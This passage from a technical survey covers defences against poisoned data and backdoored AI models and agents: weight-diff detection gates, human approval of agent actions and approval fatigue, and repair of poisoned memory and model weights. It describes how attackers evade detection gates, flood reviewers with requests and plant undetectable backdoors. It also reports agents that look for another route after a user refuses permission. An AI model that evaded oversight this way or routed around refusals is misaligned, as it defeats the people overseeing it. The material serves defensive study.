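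Another approach is to let the model write freely and see whether it repeats any of its poisoned training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model with a backdoor involving Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have triggered it. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner also starts from text the model has memorised, but then tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 20%.

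A gate can also compare the weights before and after an update. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to a different address whenever a secret phrase was present. A fixed script wrote a one-page list of the words that the weight changes affected most, and a language model compared this page with a short description of the update's intended purpose.

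The gate flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new address was intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. This roughly matches what "unauthorised" means, since the same change in the weights can be right or wrong depending on what the company asked for. In a version of the deletion test, Bulut removed the rows that showed the new address, and the language model flagged none of the 47, so it was also using that evidence.

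However, a short script of fixed rules did about as well as the language model, with no statistically significant difference. The gate also missed all 48 backdoors in *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the whole model. If one update in 100 had a backdoor, about 7 in 10 of the gate's alarms would be false.

A simpler test did better. Bulut ran the old and new models on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the words to which the new model gave a higher probability than the old one did. From this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored updates and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of the attacker's address even when the model still wrote the correct one. A regression test that compares probabilities can therefore reveal changes that a comparison of answers would miss,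 provided the test tasks resemble the ones the backdoor affects, as these six web requests did.

Khilar, unlike Bulut, tested an attacker who knew about the gate. Khilar's method compares an updated model with several clean updates and looks for tokens to which its early layers have become unusually sensitive. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the attacker trained the model with a penalty for showing up in this measurement, the method failed every time and the backdoor still always worked. Adding that penalty requires control of the training process, which someone who only plants documents doesn't have, so this kind of gate may be more useful against poisoned data than against a dishonest supplier of finished models.

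A detector can also be so sensitive that using it is hardly different from rejecting everything. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested a detector based on weight changes. It caught every attack on two agent benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless cases on one and 100% on the other.

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) calls a backdoor *black-box undetectable* if no efficient program can distinguish the model from a clean one by querying it, and *white-box undetectable* if none can even with access to the full weights. It constructs backdoors of both kinds, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks. A regression test could find a black-box undetectable backdoor only by extraordinary luck.

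Khilar points out that these constructions require an attacker who builds the weights directly. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that poisoned data can't install such a backdoor, because an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can learn. If Kaneko is right, a developer who trains on poisoned web pages still has a chance of finding the backdoor, but a company that buys finished weights from a dishonest supplier may not.

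## Human approval of proposed changes

An employee can phone a supplier to ask whether it has really changed banks, which an automated test can't determine. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production already asked someone to approve certain actions. The value of such an approval depends on what the person can see and check, and on how closely they look.

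### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to see the exact change. A request to "update supplier details" could include a new bank account number, so the screen should show the old number next to the new one. Software that the agent can't influence has to produce this display, because an agent that has followed a fraudster's email may also describe its own proposal misleadingly.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the display matters by using 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but refused when they saw a card that separate software had generated from the email itself. Across all the attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models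 also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so these figures show how much information the agent's description left out, but not how carefully an employee would read the card.

The software must then carry out the change that the reviewer saw. European payment rules already require this for many online payments. The approval code is valid for only one amount and one payee, the payer must see both, and changing either cancels the code. Agent software often doesn't enforce this match. In four of the eight systems where Kodathala and colleagues could test for it, the action could still be changed after approval.

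The reviewer also needs to know where the new number came from and what the change will do. Here the number came from an unverified email, and the change will send every future payment for this supplier to a different account. Approval prompts often leave out the effect of a change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

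Finally, the reviewer needs time and an independent way to check. Phoning the supplier on a number the company already had is independent because the fraudster doesn't control who answers. Rereading the email or phoning the number in it doesn't provide that independence. Kodathala and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents made the same mistake. Two agents rightly distrusted an email, then asked the account that might have been compromised to confirm that the email was genuine.

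Like any endorsement, the approval should cover only this one account number. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission, and that one user in its interviews couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit behind the refusal. If the finance manager rejects the new number, the software should therefore also stop the assistant from saving it in a note and using it for a payment later.

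### How many bad changes get through

Let p be the share of bad proposals that get past the automated checks and reach a reviewer, and f the share of those that the reviewer approves. The share of all bad proposals that take effect is then

$$P(\text{takes effect}) = pf$$

If the automated checks stop 90% of bad proposals, p is 0.1. A reviewer who approves 10% of the remaining bad proposals lets through 1% of all bad proposals. A reviewer who approves 90% of them lets through 9%, only slightly less than the 10% that would get through with no reviewer.

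Harmless requests can raise f even if the reviewer is conscientious. Suppose the finance manager has an hour a day for approvals and each phone call takes five minutes. The manager can check c = 12 requests a day. If n requests arrive, and the manager phones about 12 at random and approves the others unchecked, then

$$f = 1 - \frac{c}{n} \qquad (n \ge c)$$

With 12 requests a day, f is zero, assuming that a call always exposes a fraud. With 120 requests, f is 0.9, even though 119 of them may be harmless. A manager who can pick out the few requests that change an account number can phone about all of those instead of choosing at random. Enforcing source labels can help in the same way, by limiting the questions to cases where an untrusted fact would have a real effect.

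The formula treats attention as a fixed amount of time, but people may also look less carefully at each request as the number of requests grows.

### Browser warnings

The best older evidence comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013. The warnings were about malicious software, phishing sites that steal passwords, and sites whose identity the browser couldn't verify (SSL warnings). Users could ignore any warning and continue.

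| Warning | Firefox, continued | Chrome, continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore heeded five of the six warnings, contradicting a common belief among security experts that users ignore them all. Accuracy may partly explain why people heeded some warnings more than others. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always right, but a legitimate website could trigger an SSL warning if it was badly configured, so people who had seen many false alarms had some reason to expect another.

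Chrome also showed the same SSL warning at every visit, while Firefox could remember a user's decision. If someone leaves one suspicious site but continues to a second one nine times, Firefox counts one refusal and one approval, while Chrome counts one refusal and nine approvals. Some of the gap between 33% and 70% may therefore come from counting the same decision repeatedly.

Chrome users continued past the most common SSL error 82% of the time and past expired certificates, a rarer error, 57% of the time. About half of the clicks past the common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue and advise designers to limit the number of warnings. However, the two errors also differ in kind, so the comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from the effect of error type.

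Requiring extra clicks or linking to an explanation seemed to do little to make people heed browser warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Users opened Chrome's explanation of an SSL error in only 1.6% of cases, so an approval screen shouldn't put the source of an account number behind a link.

### How often people approve agents' requests

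Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may check plans more carefully, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

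Anthropic therefore tested people with requests they should have refused. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so f in the formula was 0.86. By comparison, the simulated user in Motwani's main tests of source labels approved one bad request in ten.

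The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so f rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Repetition may not explain the whole change, because people who click quickly get through more requests.

The 86% figure is best treated as rough, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a finance manager does. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since the testers' results supported its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check called auto mode.

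Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constantly asking people, but points out that it still misses 11%. If people approved the missed commands at the testers' 86% rate, combining auto mode with human approval would let through 9.5% of the commands (0.11 × 0.86).

Anthropic's figures allow a better estimate. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of them. For proposals that reach a reviewer after the automated check, f is therefore 110/116, or 0.95, and the two gates together let through 10.4%, so adding the person would barely have helped. Reviewers who saw far fewer requests might do better, but the study didn't test that.

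Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In an earlier analysis of Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. That share rises to more than 40% as users gain experience, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be supervising the work instead of approving actions in advance. This can suit code on a test machine, but it is less suitable for a bank transfer, which may be irreversible by the time anyone interrupts.

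### Keeping reviewers attentive

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Frequent requests make people approve by habit. Seeing the agent's answer first makes them more likely to agree with it. Over months, they also get less practice at the work, so they become worse at noticing when something is wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this last problem an irony of automation, because the operator takes over only in the difficult cases but has had little practice with the easy ones.

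The position paper reports no new experiment and draws its evidence from many kinds of automated system. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan that is already under way. This difference makes the user's task harder, but only long-term studies of the same reviewers could show whether people adapt to it.

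The argument most relevant to poisoning concerns approvals that developers later use as training signals. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, and training on that approval makes the agent more likely to write such summaries. The next reviewer finds it even easier to approve without checking. This can happen without an attacker, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including giving reviewers breaks, grouping related changes, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They also recommend *role separation*, which means the reviewer shouldn't benefit from an approval. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on paying invoices quickly is a poor choice to check account numbers.

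Another remedy is to plant known errors among the proposals and see whether reviewers catch them. This gives a company a direct estimate of f. If the finance manager approves 3 of 20 planted account changes, the estimate is 15%, though with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The software must prevent planted changes from taking effect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results for other purposes.

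The simplest remedy is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what commands can affect, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. In the earlier example, that would reduce requests from 120 a day to about 19, and f from 0.9 to 0.37. But someone has to configure the sandbox correctly, and it can't make a false account number in memory safe to use. According to the same paper, "always allow" settings also reduce fatigue, but only by letting more actions through unchecked.

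### Attacks on the reviewer's attention

An attacker can try to raise f by making an agent or a tool send many requests. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the connections between agents and outside tools, includes sudden floods of requests and a slower attack in which weeks of harmless requests teach the user to approve everything from one tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it on purpose.

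Software can merge duplicate requests, limit how many an agent may send and lock it out after repeated refusals. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test seven agent systems for such limits, and none limited floods of requests within a single run. Their own system had limits, but floods still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated human approver. An attacker who can trigger the lockout can also stop the agent from submitting a supplier's genuine change.

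Attackers may also try to overload an automated reviewer. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies such denial-of-service attacks on the models that guard agents. When the reviewer stops working, the company has to hold every proposal or let some through unchecked. Holding them is safer for account numbers, but stopping the company's payments might be enough for the attacker. An attacker who causes enough needless questions and refusals may also annoy a user into switching the reviewer off.

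### AllPath's six proposals

*AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a rare account of human approval in daily use. AllPath is a personal trading agent that buys and sells shares at live market prices with simulated money. Each night it reviews the day and may propose changes to its trading rules. Those rules are persistent state because they determine what the agent buys and sells on later days.

Ordinary code checks every proposal before it takes effect. The current file must be identical to the one the agent started from, the version number must increase, and the agent may not change its own level of authority. The operator sees the agent's reasons and a comparison of the proposal with the current rules. The software generates a new comparison each time. For a share order, the screen also shows the price that triggered the order, the current price and whether the market is open.

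Over two and a half weeks in August 2026, the agent proposed six changes based on its nightly reviews, and all six passed the code checks. The operator approved four and rejected two. One of the approved changes fixed a limit on the size of a holding that the agent had noticed never had any effect. The rule required the holding to be "less than 12", meaning 12%, but the software recorded 12% as 0.12.

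The agent made both rejected proposals after prices had risen above the levels at which it was supposed to buy. It proposed buying near the new price, but the operator believed that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. No code check could have settled this disagreement, because both strategies were properly written and internally consistent.

These six cases show that a person can reject a change for reasons that the automated checks don't cover. This happened in two of the six (33%), but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Nobody established which decisions were right, so the rejected purchases might have made money. None of the proposals came from an attacker, so the cases can't be used to estimate f. The operator was Zhang, the paper's first author, who had no real money at risk and was probably unusually interested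 in the agent's proposals.

Approval took a median of 8.8 hours, and one decision took more than three days over a weekend. Zhang and Li then let the nightly changes take effect without approval for five weeks. The code checks accepted all 56 changes, each within about two minutes. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days, which would be far too late to stop a payment to a fraudster. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, but it shows that review continued after the changes had taken effect.

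During the same five weeks, the operator still had to approve changes proposed by the agent's chat assistant, and accepted 53 of the 54 they decided on (98%). That rate is close to the 97% for Claude Code, but it needn't mean the operator had stopped paying attention, because they may have discussed many of the changes in the chat before the assistant proposed them.

### Code review and the xz backdoor

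Open-source software projects have used human approval for decades. A contributor proposes a change, and other people can see which lines it would add or remove. Automated tests run, reviewers ask questions, and nothing enters the official version until a *maintainer*, someone with authority over the project, accepts it. The project keeps a history of who wrote and accepted each change. This process gives reviewers most of what they need, but many projects depend on a few volunteers with little time.

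The 2024 attack on xz, a compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system, exploited that dependence. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the project's only maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions containing a backdoor that could have given outsiders control of affected computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached some test versions of Linux, but few computers in ordinary use.

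Jia Tan's earlier contributions showed skill but were poor evidence of honesty, since a patient attacker might make two years of useful changes just as an honest volunteer would. Such an attacker makes a hundred good changes so that reviewers will check the next one less closely, and a reviewer who does so is helping the attack. The slower attack in *MCP-38* is similar, but it exploits a user's habits instead of a project's trust.

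Promoting the contributor to maintainer made the problem worse because the person proposing changes could then approve them too. Clark and Wilson's separation of duties would require a second maintainer to approve every release, however long the first had been with the project. A project with only one active maintainer can't follow that rule without finding more help, and whoever offers it may be the attacker.

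### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a similar problem with products that keep changing after approval. If a medical device maker had to reapply for every software update, patients would wait longer for improvements, and the regulator would have to review many routine changes. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The agency's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers devices that use AI.

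*FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the intended changes, the methods the manufacturer will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could specify the test images and how many tumours the new version may miss. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, while some other changes still require one.

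This lets experts make one careful decision about a whole class of updates instead of many hurried ones. The safety of each update then depends on the tests in the plan. If the same supplier provides both the training and test images, a poisoned update could pass, as it did in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments with distorted pictures. The plan should therefore require test images from a separate source.

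The European Union's AI Act treats planned changes to *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, in a similar way. A system that continues to learn doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and included in the original assessment. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks barely address whether reviewers can realistically do what the rules require.

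Article 15 addresses manipulated learning more directly. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

These obligations don't apply yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Even then, an assistant that pays a company's suppliers probably wouldn't be covered, because the Act doesn't list paying invoices as a high-risk use.

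## Finding and undoing a poisoned update

If a finance manager approves a fraudster's account number, or an automated test passes a model with a backdoor, the company has to find the change and reverse it. An agent's runtime can delete a memory entry quickly, but a document planted in the training data is harder to undo because its effect is spread through the model's weights.

Deleting a known poisoned entry from an agent's memory usually works. In *MemPoison* (2026), more than 90% of poisoned responses became clean after the researchers deleted the planted entry and the agent searched its memory again. But the researchers already knew which entry to delete. A company may have to find the entry first, along with everything the agent derived from it.

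### Retracting a source and its descendants

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a secret code, built a summary of its memory, and deleted the record that contained the code. A single question still recovered the code about two thirds of the time, while agents that had not received it never produced it. The summary copied its source records word for word, so an ordinary summary might preserve less. But even when no entry held the whole code, three models reassembled it from separately stored parts in 62% to 99% of cases.

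In a privacy study by Saleh and colleagues, recovery of deleted information fell to zero when the software removed every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the surviving records. The researchers had a complete list of each summary's sources, which many agents lack. A false account number can also survive in summaries after the record it came from is deleted.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that treats each kind of descendant of a bad entry differently. It revokes conclusions drawn from the entry, withholds summaries until it can rebuild them, marks reversible actions for correction, and logs irreversible ones, such as a refund. A check of 5.5 million states of a small version found no case where a recorded descendant stayed active. However, the software leaves a note in place if nobody recorded that it came from the bad entry.

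Retracting a source can also remove true facts. *Stashbird* (2026) limits this loss by listing the set P(x) of past episodes that support each fact x. When the user deletes episode d, the software updates the set:

$$P(x) \leftarrow P(x) \setminus \{d\}$$

A fact stays as long as any support for it remains. Suppose a fraudster's email gives the supplier's real address and a false account number. When the company retracts the email, the address stays if an old invoice also contains it, but the number is removed. If the fraudster sent the number in two emails, the company has to retract both to remove it.

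Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, compared seven repair procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. If E is the share of planted content removed, U the share of useful content kept and R the resistance to the poison coming back, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\,R$$

Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. Retracting content by source also worked in Motwani's tests when the runtime had kept the labels.

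The hardest entries to repair combined a planted instruction with a legitimate fact from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed the instruction without destroying the fact, so Munirathinam's tool leaves such entries to a person. The benchmark is small, and Munirathinam built both it and the memory software.

A gentler approach is to weaken suspect memories and later restore the harmless ones. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), restoring them raised a medical records agent's accuracy from 67% to 85% without changing the attack's success rate.

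### Repair often loses good memories

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed planted content from when it was first written to memory through to repair. They tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In one example, a supplier's document contains payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent saves them without the expiry date, and on 13 July it pays an obsolete account.

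After the agent saved the planted content, the researchers made two copies of its memory. With one copy, they gave the agent a task in which the content could cause harm. With the other, they asked it to check its memory against the company's authoritative files and correct anything unsafe, without telling it which entry was false.

The planted content got into memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%. The agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3% of the poisoned memories, but kept every required good memory in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. A language model judged most of these results, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators about 91% of the time.

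Repair rates depended heavily on the software around the model. Averaged over all memory systems and models, OpenClaw repaired 70% of its poisoned memories without losing anything required, compared with 42% for Hermes. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, the figures were 93% and 24%.

A real repair could be harder than these, which began before the agents had used the false entry or built anything on it. The agents also had reliable files to compare their memories with. But a user who already knows which account number is wrong can point the agent to it.

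### When an agent copies its own errors

False records can multiply without further help from an attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions from stored records and add each answer to the store. Records are never deleted, so a false one can only be diluted.

Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, 173 ended with a clear majority of false records, 39 ended with mostly true records, and 8 ended in between. The outcome depended on how readily the model copied a falsehood as the share of false records it retrieved grew. When all the retrieved records were false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the real-world facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Models would probably copy a false supplier account number often, because they have no prior knowledge of the real one.

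With the same number of corrections, between 20% and 40% of runs ended with a false majority, depending on when the corrections arrived. A gate that favoured consistent answers raised the false share to 99.3% for every model, because the falsehoods agreed with one another. Marking where records came from helped only if the marks were related to whether the records were true.

These runs drew records at random, and ranking them by similarity to the question instead changed the share of captured runs by 50 percentage points. Most agents also start with far fewer false records than these did. Still, removing a wrong number is a better repair than adding a note correcting it, because the agent may retrieve the number without the note.

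Harmless memories don't reliably neutralize a poisoned one either. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a long harmless history weakened planted entries in every memory system tested, but poisoning remained effective.

### Four ways to repair a model

| Remedy | What the developer needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A version saved before the poison | Loses all later learning |
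| Retrain without the suspect data | The original data and a complete list of the poison | High cost, and missed poison can restore the backdoor |
| Continue training on clean data | Enough suitable clean data | May leave a rare trigger intact |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually the poisoned examples or the trigger | Results vary by attack and model |

If the poison arrived during fine-tuning, the simplest remedy is to return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the fine-tuning with clean data. If it arrived during pretraining, the last clean checkpoint may be too old to be useful. Starting again can then cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

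Retraining removes all of the poison's influence only if the developer finds all of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining was not enough. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining examples teach the new model the same trigger. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents and the developer found 90% of them, 250 would remain, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough for the gibberish backdoor in their experiments.

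*Approximate unlearning* aims to approximate the result of retraining with much less compute. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model. They gave each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the original training compute. None consistently matched a model retrained without the poison.

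One of the eight methods was further training on clean data. After an attack meant to make the image classifier worse overall had cut its accuracy to 69.6%, this method raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed against attacks on particular images, even though overall accuracy looked good.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, based on tests with simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that clean training barely affects. The second reason would also help explain why Souly and colleagues' language switch faded so slowly under general clean training.

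*MUBox* (2025) later tested unlearning methods on poisoned data that had already been identified. Their success varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the setting. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods perform much worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the poisoned data.

One exception is Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter unusually much to the identified poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple image backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples had been identified. Retraining without those examples would have kept most of the poison. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original version was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, so its success against one backdoor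 doesn't carry over to every attack.

### How unlearning can move a backdoor

A common unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, trains the model to do badly on the poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose a classifier gives each class k a score z_k and a probability p_k, and the backdoor's target is class t. Considering only the scores, one step of gradient ascent changes them to

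$$z_t' = z_t - \eta(1-p_t), \qquad z_k' = z_k + \eta p_k \quad (k \ne t)$$

Suppose a business story contains a trigger that makes the classifier call it sports. The classifier assigns probabilities of 90% to sports, 7% to world news, 2% to business and 1% to science. The repair step lowers the score for sports, but raises the score for world news more than the score for business. After enough steps, the trigger may make the classifier answer "world news". The repair would then appear successful in a test that only checks for "sports".

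Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. On several text classifiers, this reduced the trigger's effect more than existing methods did. But the method requires a known or reconstructed trigger, and auditors who find a strange preference may not find what triggers it.

A developer who sees a bad output but doesn't know its cause can try to trace it to the training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this by estimating which examples influenced the output, so that the developer can remove them. The developer must still have the training data and know which examples each model version used.

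### What to record before an attack

The company needs four kinds of record:

- earlier versions of the memory, skills and model
- the source of every item, including items that the agent derived from others
- the inputs to each update, including each training run
- every outside action, with the memory entries and model version behind it

Earlier versions matter because deleting a false value doesn't restore the true one. In *MoM* (2026), an agent stored a location, accepted a false change, and then learned that the change was an error. Memory systems that kept their history still had the original location in every case, while those that overwrote old entries never did. Keeping the history isn't enough, though. One system, Graphiti, kept the old location every time but never restored it, because it had no operation for making an old entry current again.

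A summary without its sources is also hard to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested memory systems that kept a conclusion but lost the information behind it, and found that later models lacked what they needed to correct it. A source label may not be enough either. According to *MemShift* (2026), three formats for moving memories between systems record where an entry came from, but not which versions of the definitions it depended on. If a company changes its definition of "approved supplier", it may be unable to tell which of the agent's old lists used the previous one.

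The action log has to show whatever influenced an action, even if it was a bad reason to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, point out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. A log that lists only supporting evidence would therefore omit the poisoned entry. Their survey also found few systems that reported protecting their logs against tampering. In Munirathinam's software, for example, anyone who can write to the database file can alter the log.

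An archive kept for repair can preserve personal information that someone has asked the company to delete. The company can restrict access to old versions and set a date for erasing them, but it can't use a version for repair after erasing it.

### A false account number found after 30 sessions

Suppose the assistant saves a fraudster's account number in session 1, and nobody notices until the supplier complains in session 30. The table shows what the company can restore if it kept the necessary records.

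| Session | What happened | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant replaced the supplier's real number with the false one | Delete the false number and restore the old one |
| 6 | It paid a $20,000 invoice | Ask the bank to recall the money |
| 10 | It merged the number into a summary with the supplier's new delivery terms | Rebuild the summary without the fraudster's email |
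| 14 | It wrote a payment skill containing the false number | Withdraw the skill and rebuild it |
| 21 | It paid another $20,000 invoice | Ask the bank to recall the money |
| 25 | It sent the number to a sister company | Warn the sister company, which must repair its own records |

The company should first stop payments to the false account and save a copy of the current memory as evidence. It can then trace the session 21 payment back through the skill to the email, and search for everything else derived from that email.

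Restoring the whole memory to its state before session 1 would remove the false number, the summary and the skill. It would also erase the delivery terms and everything else the assistant had learned in 30 sessions. If the company kept the trusted inputs, it could process them again, but the assistant might summarise them differently. Retracting only the email and its descendants would keep more of the memory, but it works only if the links between them are complete. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a rollback can be complete only with respect to the descendants someone has discovered.

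The email also has to be quarantined, or the assistant could read it again and save the same number. Someone should then phone the supplier to confirm the restored number, because the supplier may have legitimately changed its number since session 1.

A test in a fresh session should ask the assistant to prepare a payment without sending it. The company should also search the stored files directly, because *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that failing to find something through the agent is not enough evidence that the agent has forgotten it. If a developer trained a model on the assistant's logs during those 30 sessions, that model needs its own check.

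None of these steps reverses the two payments. Whether the company recovers any of the $40,000 it sent the fraudster depends on the banks and on how quickly the fraudster moved the money.
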